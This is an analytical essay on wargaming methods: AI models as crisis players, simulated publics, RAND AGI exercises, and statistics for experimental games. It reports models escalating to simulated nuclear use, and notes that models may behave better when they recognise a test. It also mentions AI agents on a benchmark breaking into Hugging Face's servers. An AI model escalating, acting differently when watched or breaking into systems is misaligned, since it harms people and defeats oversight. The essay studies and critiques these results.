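In one of the best-known experiments, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national decision-makers in crises involving invasions and cyberattacks, and scored how far each escalated over time. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed initial escalation. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning didn't prevent it.

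Lamparth and colleagues' simulated Taiwan crisis, also from 2024, had the advantage of including human experts for comparison. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Payne's own experiment, published in February 2026, is more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each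 had a numerical escalation score that the models couldn't see.

Payne counts tactical nuclear weapon use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The first figure may be slightly too high, because he counts any action that scores at least 450 as use, and a threat against an enemy's cities scores 850 even if no weapon has gone off. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's accidents, which sometimes make an action more extreme than the one the player chose. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

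GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In two of the four deadline scenarios, players were also told that their state or regime was about to be destroyed. But GPT-5.2 also used the nuclear options in a race for mineral rights, where only the economy was at stake, so the threat of destruction can't fully explain its escalation.

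### Training text or the rules of the game

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, April 2026) argues that such results should be expected, given the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training text.

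A reply in War on the Rocks suggests that the game itself causes the escalation. Models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first test, the players set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, the organisers explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

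The authors ran each test only a few times and concede that their results can't settle the matter. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no set goals in the first two tests and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. The authors don't know which of these two differences explains the different results.

Payne's rules give their hypothesis some support. On each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gets five points ahead wins outright. Strategic threats count for less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, which gives players a reason to use one. A player who makes even a symbolic concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much, which makes it less surprising that no model ever did. The scenario texts also encourage escalation. According to one, the side that strikes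 first will probably survive and dominate, and success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another game, Claude justified a threat against cities by quoting a line from its brief, "this opportunity may not come again".

Snow Globe provides a more controlled test of a brief's effect. Hogan and Brennen had two models play the leaders of Azuristan and Crimsonia, invented countries that both claim a province. A "dove" brief told a leader to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" brief put national aims first even if that required a war. They ran each combination of briefs 20 times. War broke out once with two doves, four times with a single hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The difference between one and 14 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between one and four could be.

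The opposite incentive appears in Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, where a model played Russia under instructions that penalised escalation. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Side by side, the games look like this:

| Game | What the brief or rules rewarded | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Gaining territory by escalating further than the opponent | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |
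| War on the Rocks, first two tests | Nothing in particular | Avoided war |
| War on the Rocks, third test | Settling the dispute on Red's terms | Used nuclear weapons |
| Hogan and Brennen, two doves | Avoiding war | Fought in 1 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen, two hawks | National aims, even at the cost of war | Fought in 14 of 20 runs |
| Wolfe | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Kept pressure below open conflict |

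The pattern fits the reply, but these games used different models and different methods of adjudication. The rules also can't fully explain the results. In Payne's scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of the same scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling. Something about the models must explain that difference. Having a goal doesn't always lead to war either. Chupilkin's brief gave every model the aim of forcing another government to change its policy, but average willingness to attack was only about 21 out of 100.

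The two explanations are compatible. An objective may give the model a reason to win, and the strategic literature may supply its ideas about how to do so. Researchers could separate the two by running the same models through four versions, with and without an objective and with and without a menu. They could also give the same brief to people. If the people escalated just as often, there would be little need to explain the models' escalation by their training text. Panda and Reddie's hypothesis is harder to test directly, because developers rarely disclose what text they trained a model on, but a researcher could train an open model further on accounts of successful de-escalation and see whether it plays differently.

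### Models and people at the same table

Wolfe's exercise took place in November 2025 at George Mason University's National Security Institute. ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and its five turns covered about 24 hours. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels, stopped exports of Arctic oil, complained to the UN Security Council and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed about whether to continue.

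The attachés and outside specialists on Russia thought the model's play was coherent and recognisably Russian in its use of ambiguity, but too rational. It proposed an environmental conference at one point, but never tried a personal approach from one head of state to another or the sudden, disproportionate gestures they associate with Vladimir Putin.

Wolfe attributes much of this to the brief, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. That seems right, so the exercise provides little evidence of whether a model could play Putin convincingly. The exercise also had no second group facing a Russia played by human experts, so nobody can tell whether a person with the same brief would have been any less rational.

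Models can also advise human players. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, describe a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel held in April 2025 for six people, each with an AI assistant. The players chose from six temperaments, including a pacifist and an aggressor. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. (Since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, at least one player evidently didn't answer.)

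Two details from the preparations matter more for validity. First, the team wrote a personalised assistant for each player in a trial run, but the assistants behaved much alike. Second, Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned temperament called for something else, though larger models followed their briefs more closely. This shows that a model can ignore its brief in a peaceful direction too, which is hard to explain by training text full of threats.

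An assistant can also bring in knowledge that the organisers tried to keep out. The assistants in the April game mixed real-world facts with the fictional scenario, which the players liked. But in an exercise about how soon a cabinet would suspect a rogue AI, an assistant trained on *AI 2027* could suggest that explanation in the first turn. The exercise would then show how officials respond to an adviser's suggestion, which is useful to know, but not how soon they would suspect a rogue AI themselves.

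### An AI incident and Canada's AI strategy

Few of these experiments concern AI governance, but Hogan and Brennen simulated HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. Players draw an incident at random, then a series of complications, and say how they would respond to each. A small group of people might need 20 minutes or more to play, while Snow Globe finished in under a minute. Its answers covered technical, human and institutional aspects of the incident.

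A single model stood in for the whole group. It could write a well-rounded answer, but it had no other players to disagree with, and much of what RAND learned from Robot Insurgency came from disagreements between players. Giving different models the roles of lawyer and data scientist might help, since Hogan and Brennen found that such roles change what a model brings up.

In November 2026, Das, Leduc and Guha published *Conditional Endorsement*, a much larger simulation of how Canadians with different skills might react to the national AI strategy their government had released in June. They used a representative survey of adults to create 3,200 personas, each with details such as age, job, education and use of digital devices. GPT-5-mini played each persona and rated 20 policies on a six-point scale.

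The personas supported the policy in 99.5% of ratings, but they expected to benefit personally in only 56.4% and expected the policy to improve people's understanding of AI in 35.9%. Among personas who had never used a digital device, just 12.3% expected to benefit.

Das and colleagues rightly refuse to treat these numbers as estimates of public opinion. Real Canadians publicly questioned whether the strategy would do anything for ordinary people, and no real public supports 20 government policies almost unanimously. The gap between people who do and don't use digital devices may be an artefact too. Each persona's description stated how much the persona used these devices, so the ratings may only reflect the model's assumptions about people who are offline.

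The researchers also paired personas who had rated the same policy very differently and had them discuss it. In 91.6% of the 1,533 conversations, the second speaker began by agreeing. The instructions encouraged this by asking speakers to add something new, but models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. This tendency would be a serious flaw in an exercise about a dispute between governments.

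The conversations did produce some useful ideas. One pair's exchange included the possibility that people on social assistance might lose their benefits if they accepted a grant for AI training. A civil servant can check whether that is true, even though no Canadian said it. The simulation can be used to identify possible problems, and the researchers recommend comparing its output with real people's answers before using it for anything more.

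### Cheap runs and human data

Models' greatest advantage is that, unlike people, they can replay a turn without remembering it. Researchers can give a model the same history with one fact changed, such as whether the cyberattack came from terrorists or China, and the first version will not influence its response to the second. They can do this hundreds of times for each fact, which gives a degree of internal validity that no exercise with people can match.

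Running a game many times with a language model improves internal validity only for claims about the model. In a hypothetical example, a model playing the American government asks China for help in 60% of runs, while real committees would do so in 30% of cases. After 1,000 runs, the researcher would know the model's rate to within about three percentage points. More runs would shrink that margin, but not the 30-point difference between the model and the committees.

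Panda and Reddie's core objection to using language models as players is that wargames are a way of studying human judgment. In their view, the data are valuable because they come from people, who bring institutional experience, career habits and a tolerance for risk that they may never have put into words. A debriefing reveals some of this. A model can also explain its moves, and at greater length, but Chupilkin cites earlier work in which models' explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers.

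The reply in War on the Rocks agrees that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war, but argues that machines' decisions are also worth studying because people and AI systems may well make such decisions together in future. This argument is strong for AI governance exercises, since one of the characters is often an AI. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person has to imagine how an AI system would behave, while a language model in that role would at least be a real AI system. However, the model, like the person, would not be a superintelligence, and it might behave better than usual if it recognised that it was being tested.

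Models are also useful for preparing an exercise. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to look for contradictions in a scenario and to draft answers to questions that players might ask. A designer could also run the exercise 200 times overnight with models as players and, if one option always wins, fix the rules before inviting officials to play.

### Safeguards

Each role needs its own instance of a model, with a private history containing only what the character has learned. An ordinary computer program should pass messages between the players, because a model that handles everyone's messages might leak them. The adjudicator has to see everything, so it should write a separate news update for each team. It is better to use a different model for the adjudicator than for the players, because if the same model does both, its plans will tend to succeed for the reasons it expected.

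Organisers should run the exercise with several models from different developers and report the results for each. An average over Payne's three models would hide that GPT-5.2 was cautious in one kind of game and ruthless in another. Agreement between models is only weak confirmation, though, because they were all trained on much of the same text.

Organisers should check for recall before play, in a separate conversation. They can give the model the opening of the scenario and ask what happens next or who was behind the attack. A correct answer means the scenario is unusable with that model, but a wrong answer or a denial doesn't show that it is safe to use. A better check is to change the scenario's answer. If organisers rewrite the clues in Robot Insurgency to point to terrorists and the model still names a rogue AI as the likely culprit, it is probably relying on its training data rather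 than the clues. To reduce the risk of recall, organisers can choose historical events that took place after the model's release, and they should keep invented scenarios unpublished until they have finished using them.

They should also reword the brief several times without changing the facts, for instance by changing names or reordering the options. If the decisions change, the wording caused the change. Chupilkin recommends treating the information a model has about being tested as a factor in the experiment. One set of runs could mention a test, and another could present the task as routine staff work. A result that appears in only one set shouldn't support a general conclusion.

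The most important safeguard is a human comparison group that gets the same brief, options and time limits. The group can be much smaller than the number of model runs, as long as it is large enough to show whether a change in the scenario moves people in the same direction as the models. Where researchers already know how people behave, they can compare the models with that instead. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tests whether groups of models reproduce known effects from human groups, including the difference between puzzles where everyone has the same information and puzzles where some of it is private. A model that fails such a test should not be used to simulate a cabinet whose members each have private information.

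## What the record of a set of games can show

Language models leave a complete transcript of every game they play. Exercises with people mostly leave notes and memories, which researchers turn into findings. Someone writes down a player's remark, researchers group it with similar remarks from other runs into a theme, and the theme becomes a recommendation to a government. Each step leaves something out, and some steps add things that no player said.

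### From a remark to a recommendation

In RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency, notetakers recorded issues, missing capabilities and missing "playbooks", or ready-made response plans. Smith and colleagues explain that the notes included both what players asked for and what the discussion implied they would need. Analysts who had watched the runs then read the notes and picked out the issues on which decisions had depended. They identified seven issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

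Some of these entries contain more of the analysts' thinking than others. In two runs, players discussed how the public would react, including whether people would panic or try to fight the machines themselves. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to track how threatened the public feels, which is a reasonable inference but, by their account, not one the players made.

Reports on these games usually give the number of groups that raised a point. In one report, for example, all four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, while only one pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone network. But the report lists both points as numbered capabilities, so anyone who copies out only the headings loses the number of groups behind each.

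A summary can also present players' opinions as findings. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven runs in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. One of its main takeaways says players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. But the players were former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers acting as the president's advisers. No real audience received the messages, so the players can't have learned from the games why such messages succeed. They may have already believed this explanation or picked it up from the scenario.

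RAND recommends retraining workers and teaching people about AI to build public trust. The players' discussions can show that they considered trust important, but studies of retraining are needed to show whether it increases trust.

### Notes on a template and notes from memory

For the Societal Warfare runs, RAND gave its notetakers a standard template. The template makes runs easier to compare, because an empty space under "playbooks" suggests that the notetaker listened for playbooks and heard none. But it also directs the notetakers' attention, so someone listing capabilities may not write down that a player changed her mind, or that one former official did half the talking.

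RAND used a template again for 26 runs, held between April 2025 and May 2026, about economic disruption and its effects on business and civil society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that an internal AI tool combined the notes and that people then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers can check accuracy fairly easily by looking up each statement in the notes. To check completeness, they have to read all 26 sets of notes for anything the tool left out, which is most of the work the tool was meant to save. The tool is probably most likely to leave out points that came up only once, such as an objection from one player in one run.

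Intelligence Rising had no dedicated notetakers. Its designers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each run, describing the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have forms for 17 of the 43 runs. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the runs. For the rest, the evidence is mostly three people's memories of games played up to four years earlier.

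They took some care in pooling these memories. Alexander Saeri, the one author who hadn't facilitated, gave each facilitator a document with only their own forms. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies. They then sorted all the answers into clusters on a shared online whiteboard and agreed on labels. Listing answers separately kept one person's memories from influencing the others' on the day. But the published clusters don't show whether all three had listed a storyline, or whether one had and the other two agreed when they saw it.

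It is also hard to tell how often something happened, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues use phrases such as "usually", "often" and "in quite a few games". One reader might take "quite a few" to mean eight and another 20. They could have published a tally of the eleven themes for the 17 runs with forms.

Even that tally might mislead, because facilitators may be more likely to fill in a form after an exciting run. To take an invented example, suppose 22 of the 43 runs ended in a dramatic crisis and 21 ended quietly, and facilitators filled in forms for 13 of the dramatic runs and four of the quiet ones. Then 76% of the forms would record a crisis, although only 51% of the runs ended in one. Nobody outside the team knows which runs lack a form or why.

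### No delays in 43 runs

The most striking finding from this record is that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every run. Poor record-keeping is less likely to undermine a finding that something never happened than a finding that it happened often, because a facilitator who has watched dozens of teams go ahead would probably remember one that delayed.

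It still doesn't follow that the next team would go ahead too. Assume for simplicity that the 43 runs were independent, that every one of them included the choice, and that each had the same probability p of producing a delay. The probability of seeing no delays at all is then (1 − p)⁴³. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)⁴³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 7%

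If more than about 7% of such runs really produced a delay, 43 runs without one would be unlikely. A true rate of 5% would still produce no delays in 43 runs about 11% of the time. If the facilitators have forgotten a single delay, the upper bound rises from about 7% to about 11%.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. Three people facilitated all the runs, and a facilitator who makes waiting sound pointless will do so again next month. The usual correction is to divide the number of runs by a "design effect":

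design effect = 1 + (runs per facilitator − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if two runs by the same facilitator are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if a facilitator's runs always turn out the same way. With 43/3, or 14.3, runs per facilitator and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 5. The 43 runs then carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 29%. Other assumptions give other bounds:

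| Assumed correlation | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound on delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

This finding can't provide an estimate of the correlation between runs that shared a facilitator, because all 43 runs came out the same way. For a very rough comparison, *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.20 in whether student teams completed their tasks, but that is for tasks done by the same team, not for teams that shared a facilitator. Dividing the runs into three equal groups is also a simplification, since ten runs had two or three facilitators.

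The 7% and 29% figures are upper limits on how often a delay would occur if the same facilitators ran more games under the same rules with similar players. They are not forecasts for real companies, because the calculation treats the 43 runs as a sample of such games, not of decisions by company boards. The calculation also can't correct for anything that all 43 runs shared. If the victory conditions pushed every team to deploy, games under different conditions could produce delays far more often than either limit.

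### Pausing earlier

Some teams did pause AI development before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, to allow time to verify that AI was safe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often.

Pausing early and delaying deployment are different decisions. A team that pauses early gives up progress it hasn't yet made, possibly as part of a deal with its rivals, while a team that delays deployment already has a finished system and perhaps a rival about to finish its own. The facilitator offers the delay only to a team that is about to deploy, so the most cautious teams may have stopped earlier and never faced the choice.

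A careless summary that combined the two could describe the same 43 runs as "teams often paused for safety" or "no team ever waited for safety." Readers would draw different conclusions from each about whether companies can restrain themselves.

### What RAND's reports have in common

RAND's evidence is different because similar themes recur across scenarios. Players say that the government can't attribute attacks quickly enough, that it has no plan, and that it depends on AI companies for information about their models. RAND's own scenarios may have produced some of this recurrence, which would make it weaker evidence than it seems. The table compares what players wanted with what the scenario had presented to them. It draws on Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues, Shenk and colleagues, RAND's Societal Warfare report, and Shamir and colleagues, whose European exercises centred on FlowGPT,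 a fictional AI model.

| Scenario | Runs | What players wanted | What the scenario contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Faster attribution of attacks | A cyberattack by an unknown attacker |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Ways to verify claims about AI | A company that says it has reached AGI |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Biological surveillance and early warning | An AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic |
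| Societal Warfare | 7 | Faster attribution of influence campaigns | A Chinese campaign mixed with genuine protest |
| FlowGPT | 3 | Independent evaluation of AI models | A state-backed model that criminals exploit |

Each of these needs follows closely from the plot. Smith and colleagues also explicitly invited players to consider who was behind the attack, so it isn't surprising that all four groups discussed it. The games were even more likely to find missing response plans, because one of the three questions behind the series is which playbooks somebody needs to write. RAND organised its findings from 17 games held or set in Europe under the same headings of issues, capabilities and playbooks.

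Changes between runs can have a similar effect. Smith and colleagues adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas. But if the first group had a lively argument about attribution and the team then rewrote the briefing to prompt the same argument, the next three groups' interest in attribution would not be independent confirmation. Smith and colleagues don't list the changes, so readers can't check whether anything like this happened.

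Prompted answers still have some value. A question about who launched an attack leads players to talk about attribution, but the players themselves supplied the conclusion that blaming China and blaming a rogue AI call for incompatible responses. They could also have said that existing plans were good enough, but apparently they didn't.

The best-supported theme is probably that governments need to be able to evaluate AI systems themselves. It came up when a company claimed to have reached AGI, when rogue agents took over factories and when AI disrupted the economy. It also came up among senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, who would have known little about what Washington lacks. Because the plots and players differed so much, shared prompts are a less convincing explanation, although all these exercises used RAND's "Day After" method. This suggests that informed people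 repeatedly notice the gap when they work through an AI crisis, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether filling it would change how a crisis ends. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs the ability to attribute the attack quickly, which would begin to test whether filling the gap changes the ending.

Readers also can't tell how the published runs compare with the rest. The first report covered six runs when it came out in October 2025, and Girven counted 52 at the time. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare, economic disruption and Europe cover 70 in total, and may count some runs twice. Many of the other runs may have been training sessions, or may be covered in later reports. But a theme that appeared in every published run might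 have been absent from many unpublished ones.

### Checking games against what happened later

Researchers can also compare an exercise with later events. The deliberately fast AI progress in Intelligence Rising matched those events well, but the minor role the game gave to start-ups matched them poorly.

The designers made both of these choices before play began. A realistic pace of progress makes the setting more credible, but it doesn't show that the players behaved as governments and companies do. To test the play itself, researchers would have to check something the players produced, such as the finding that governments react late.

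It is hard to decide whether a game anticipated later events, because the answer depends on how closely it had to match them. The designers say they chose Microsoft as one of the game's companies mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. That could count as anticipating OpenAI's importance or, by a stricter standard, as a miss, because OpenAI itself wasn't in the game. The designers also acknowledge that they didn't foresee ChatGPT, though they had included a surge in the popularity of AI products. Anyone who sets the standard after the event can choose one that gives the answer they want.

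Selective recall adds to the problem. Every run contains dozens of events, and when something similar to one of them happens in the world, a facilitator remembers the run that contained it and not the many that didn't. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of including, by luck, something that resembles next year's biggest AI story. The chance that at least one of 43 runs does so is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89%. A match between one game and a real event is therefore weak evidence that the games predict anything.

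The remedy is to write down predictions before the events. After a set of runs, the organisers could record how likely they think it is that the US government will own at least a tenth of a leading AI developer by the end of 2028, and name someone outside the team to judge the result. They should also record the probability they would have given before the runs. Otherwise a good forecast may only show that the organisers knew a lot about AI to begin with.

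For instance, the organisers might put the probability that the government buys the stake at 20% before the runs and 40% afterwards. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the government buys the stake, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.36, and if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.16. One prediction proves very little, but 50 would begin to show whether running the exercise improves the organisers' forecasts. Nobody can score predictions about the final deployment of AGI yet, so the list should include earlier steps, such as new laws, export controls and agreements between companies.

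### Safeguards

A transcript is the best record, because other people can check a finding against what players said. Some officials will refuse to be recorded, or will speak less freely if they agree. In that case, two notetakers can work separately and compare notes afterwards. They should write down whether a player, the facilitator or the briefing first raised each issue, to help show how much of a theme came from the prompts.

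At least two people who didn't run the exercise should then code the record, which means sorting passages or events into categories with written definitions. For a finding like the one about delays, coders need a rule for whether a delay counts as being for safety when a team waits a turn partly to make its AI safer and partly to recruit more researchers.

Borchers and colleagues provide a good model. They studied 23 student teams in cybersecurity exercises on a platform that logs every action and email. Three coders independently sorted the emails into six categories, such as requests to carry out known steps and requests to investigate a problem, and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of 0.64 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers also published their data and analysis code. They did not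 analyse spoken conversation, which makes up nearly all of a RAND exercise, so coding a RAND exercise would take more work.

Organisers should report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as well as the percentage of cases on which coders agree. If two coders each pick 5% of runs at random and mark them as having a safety delay, they will still agree on about 90% of runs. A high percentage may therefore not show that they can recognise the rare case that matters.

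Even good coding can discard useful information. When Borchers and colleagues used only their coded categories to predict which tasks teams would complete, the predictions scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the raw text and activity logs together scored 0.80. Organisers should therefore keep the original record after coding it.

They should also report every run, including uneventful and abandoned ones. A facilitator can fill in a one-page form before leaving the room. For Intelligence Rising, the form could record whether any team was ready to deploy its most advanced AI, whether it had the option to wait, what it chose and what reason it gave. A published table with one row per run, including the facilitator and scenario version, would give an exact count in place of "quite a few games" and let other researchers calculate their own bounds.

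An archive of the scenario versions, forms, notes and transcripts can help people answer questions that the organisers didn't think of. Organisers can remove names and limit access where serving officials took part. They should archive dated predictions at the same time, so that nobody can quietly revise them.

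## Testing whether one factor changes the outcome

Even a complete record of the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising wouldn't show whether a stricter law would have made teams delay their most advanced AI, because nobody ran the same game with and without such a law. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, see this as a general problem, since most wargames take place only once and there is nothing to compare the outcome with. They propose experimental wargames, which use repeated runs and random assignment.

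### From a question to a comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether better tools for tracing cyberattacks would make war less likely in a crisis like RAND's Robot Insurgency. They begin with a narrower hypothesis that the results could disprove: groups that can trace the attack within a day are less likely to recommend a military strike on China.

To test whether the tracing tool changes the outcome, they write a control version of the scenario without the tool and a treatment version with it, and keep everything else the same, including the length of the briefing. The outcome is whether the group recommends a strike. They define a strike in writing before the first run, because somebody who has already seen the results could decide to count a naval blockade if that makes the difference larger.

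The organisers then assign each group to a version at random, by coin toss or computer. If they chose themselves, they might give the tool to the groups that seemed most capable. The groups can still differ, but hawks, lawyers and tired players are equally likely to end up in either version, so their influence tends to even out over many runs.

Finally, the researchers compare the share of runs in each version that ended in a strike. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Each run counts once, however many people took part, because players who discuss a decision together don't give independent answers.

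Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Experiences with SIGNAL*, divide the work into nine steps. These include building a prototype, often a board game, and rethinking the study if the prototype can't capture the problem. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, say the finished game should be repeatable, controllable, easy to collect data from and realistic enough for the question, and that the experimenters should stay out of play.

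The existing AI exercises weren't designed to test whether one factor changes the outcome. RAND revised Robot Insurgency between runs. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave Intelligence Rising a "policy tree", which set out options for governing advanced AI. Their facilitators also improvised many rulings.

An experiment in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) shows how much improvised rulings can affect outcomes. It used an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the adjudication of their 378 actions could change. When an AI adjudicator set the odds freely and then ruled on the same actions again, 14% to 16% of the outcomes changed. When it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, 3% to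 6% did. A panel of four AI adjudicators changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successes changed by only eight. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent, but letting them improvise adds variation that could hide the effect under study.

### The wargamer's trilemma

Tightly controlling a game tends to make it less realistic or less engaging. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes this as part of the wargamer's trilemma: "Analytical utility, contextual realism, and player engagement are all in tension." Analytical utility, as the paper uses the term, is a game's ability to isolate causes and measure their effects. Contextual realism is how faithfully a game adheres to the real world, and engagement is the players' feeling of involvement and energised focus. The three goals are "at least somewhat incompatible",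 so designers have to trade some of one for more of another. Economists often use "trilemma" more strictly, to mean that only two of three goals are possible.

Realism makes it harder to test whether one factor changes the outcome, because real crises contain many details that could each explain a decision. Removing those details doesn't always help, since players may add them back themselves. In SIGNAL, some players treated the large country at the top of an invented map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though nothing on the map indicated this.

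Realism conflicts with engagement because much of real government is dull. A player who has to choose rations and uniforms for thousands of soldiers before she can answer an ultimatum will probably lose interest in the ultimatum.

Making a game engaging can conflict with making its results useful for analysis, and this matters most in experiments. Players enjoy having many possible moves and seeing their decisions change the world, but each extra option leaves fewer results for each one, so researchers need more runs. A game with one yes-or-no decision is easy to analyse, but if players aren't immersed enough to care about it, they may answer carelessly, and the data may not reflect serious decisions.

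### Nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and drones

Three well-known experiments made this trade in different ways.

Reddie and Goldblum used their online game SIGNAL to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low yield or mainly damage electronics, make nuclear use more likely. The two nuclear-armed countries had only high-yield weapons in 209 control games, and had tailored weapons as well in the other 216. The rules determined every result without an adjudicator, but players could still bluff, trade and break alliances.

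The tailored weapons made almost no difference. Judging from Reddie and Goldblum's figures, players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with tailored weapons, but the data are compatible with anything from about 33% lower to 57% higher. Leaving out the last round, when players no longer had to fear retaliation, raised the estimate to 24%, which was still not statistically significant. An analyst free to choose between those estimates after seeing both could emphasize either almost no effect or a much larger one.

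Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey with similar crises and the same difference in weapons. Nearly two-thirds of respondents with tailored weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with about a third of those without, a clearly significant difference. One explanation is that survey respondents face no consequences. Another is that people with tailored weapons had more nuclear options on their list and could pick as many as they liked. The difference shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents' highest-ranked recommendations, and it was no longer significant when they counted only the top one.

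Readers need to check which of these results a summary relies on. Goldblum and Reddie later wrote that they had found "some support" for the idea that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports no significant difference within the game. Both statements are defensible, but the support that Goldblum and Reddie describe comes mainly from the survey.

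The International Crisis Wargame was less immersive but more controlled. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) varied two factors across 115 teams: whether a team had a cyber "exploit" that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether it had a "vulnerability" that let the enemy do the same to it. Teams could have one, both or neither. Each team of four to six people acted as a cabinet and wrote a plan for a border crisis, then another for a second crisis in which the enemy invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The game had no live opponent or adjudication, and the first plan did not affect the second crisis. It took about three hours.

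| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In this game, players with only a vulnerability more often said that it had restrained them, although many scholars had expected vulnerable states to strike first out of fear. All of the roughly ten teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If half of all teams had an exploit, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰), so the difference is unlikely to be an accident. The gap between 21% and 11% is only a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

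More than 30% of the teams that were not given an exploit still wrote one into their second plan. They had brought their own beliefs about cyberattacks into the game, which made the comparison less clear and probably made the exploit's effect look smaller than it was.

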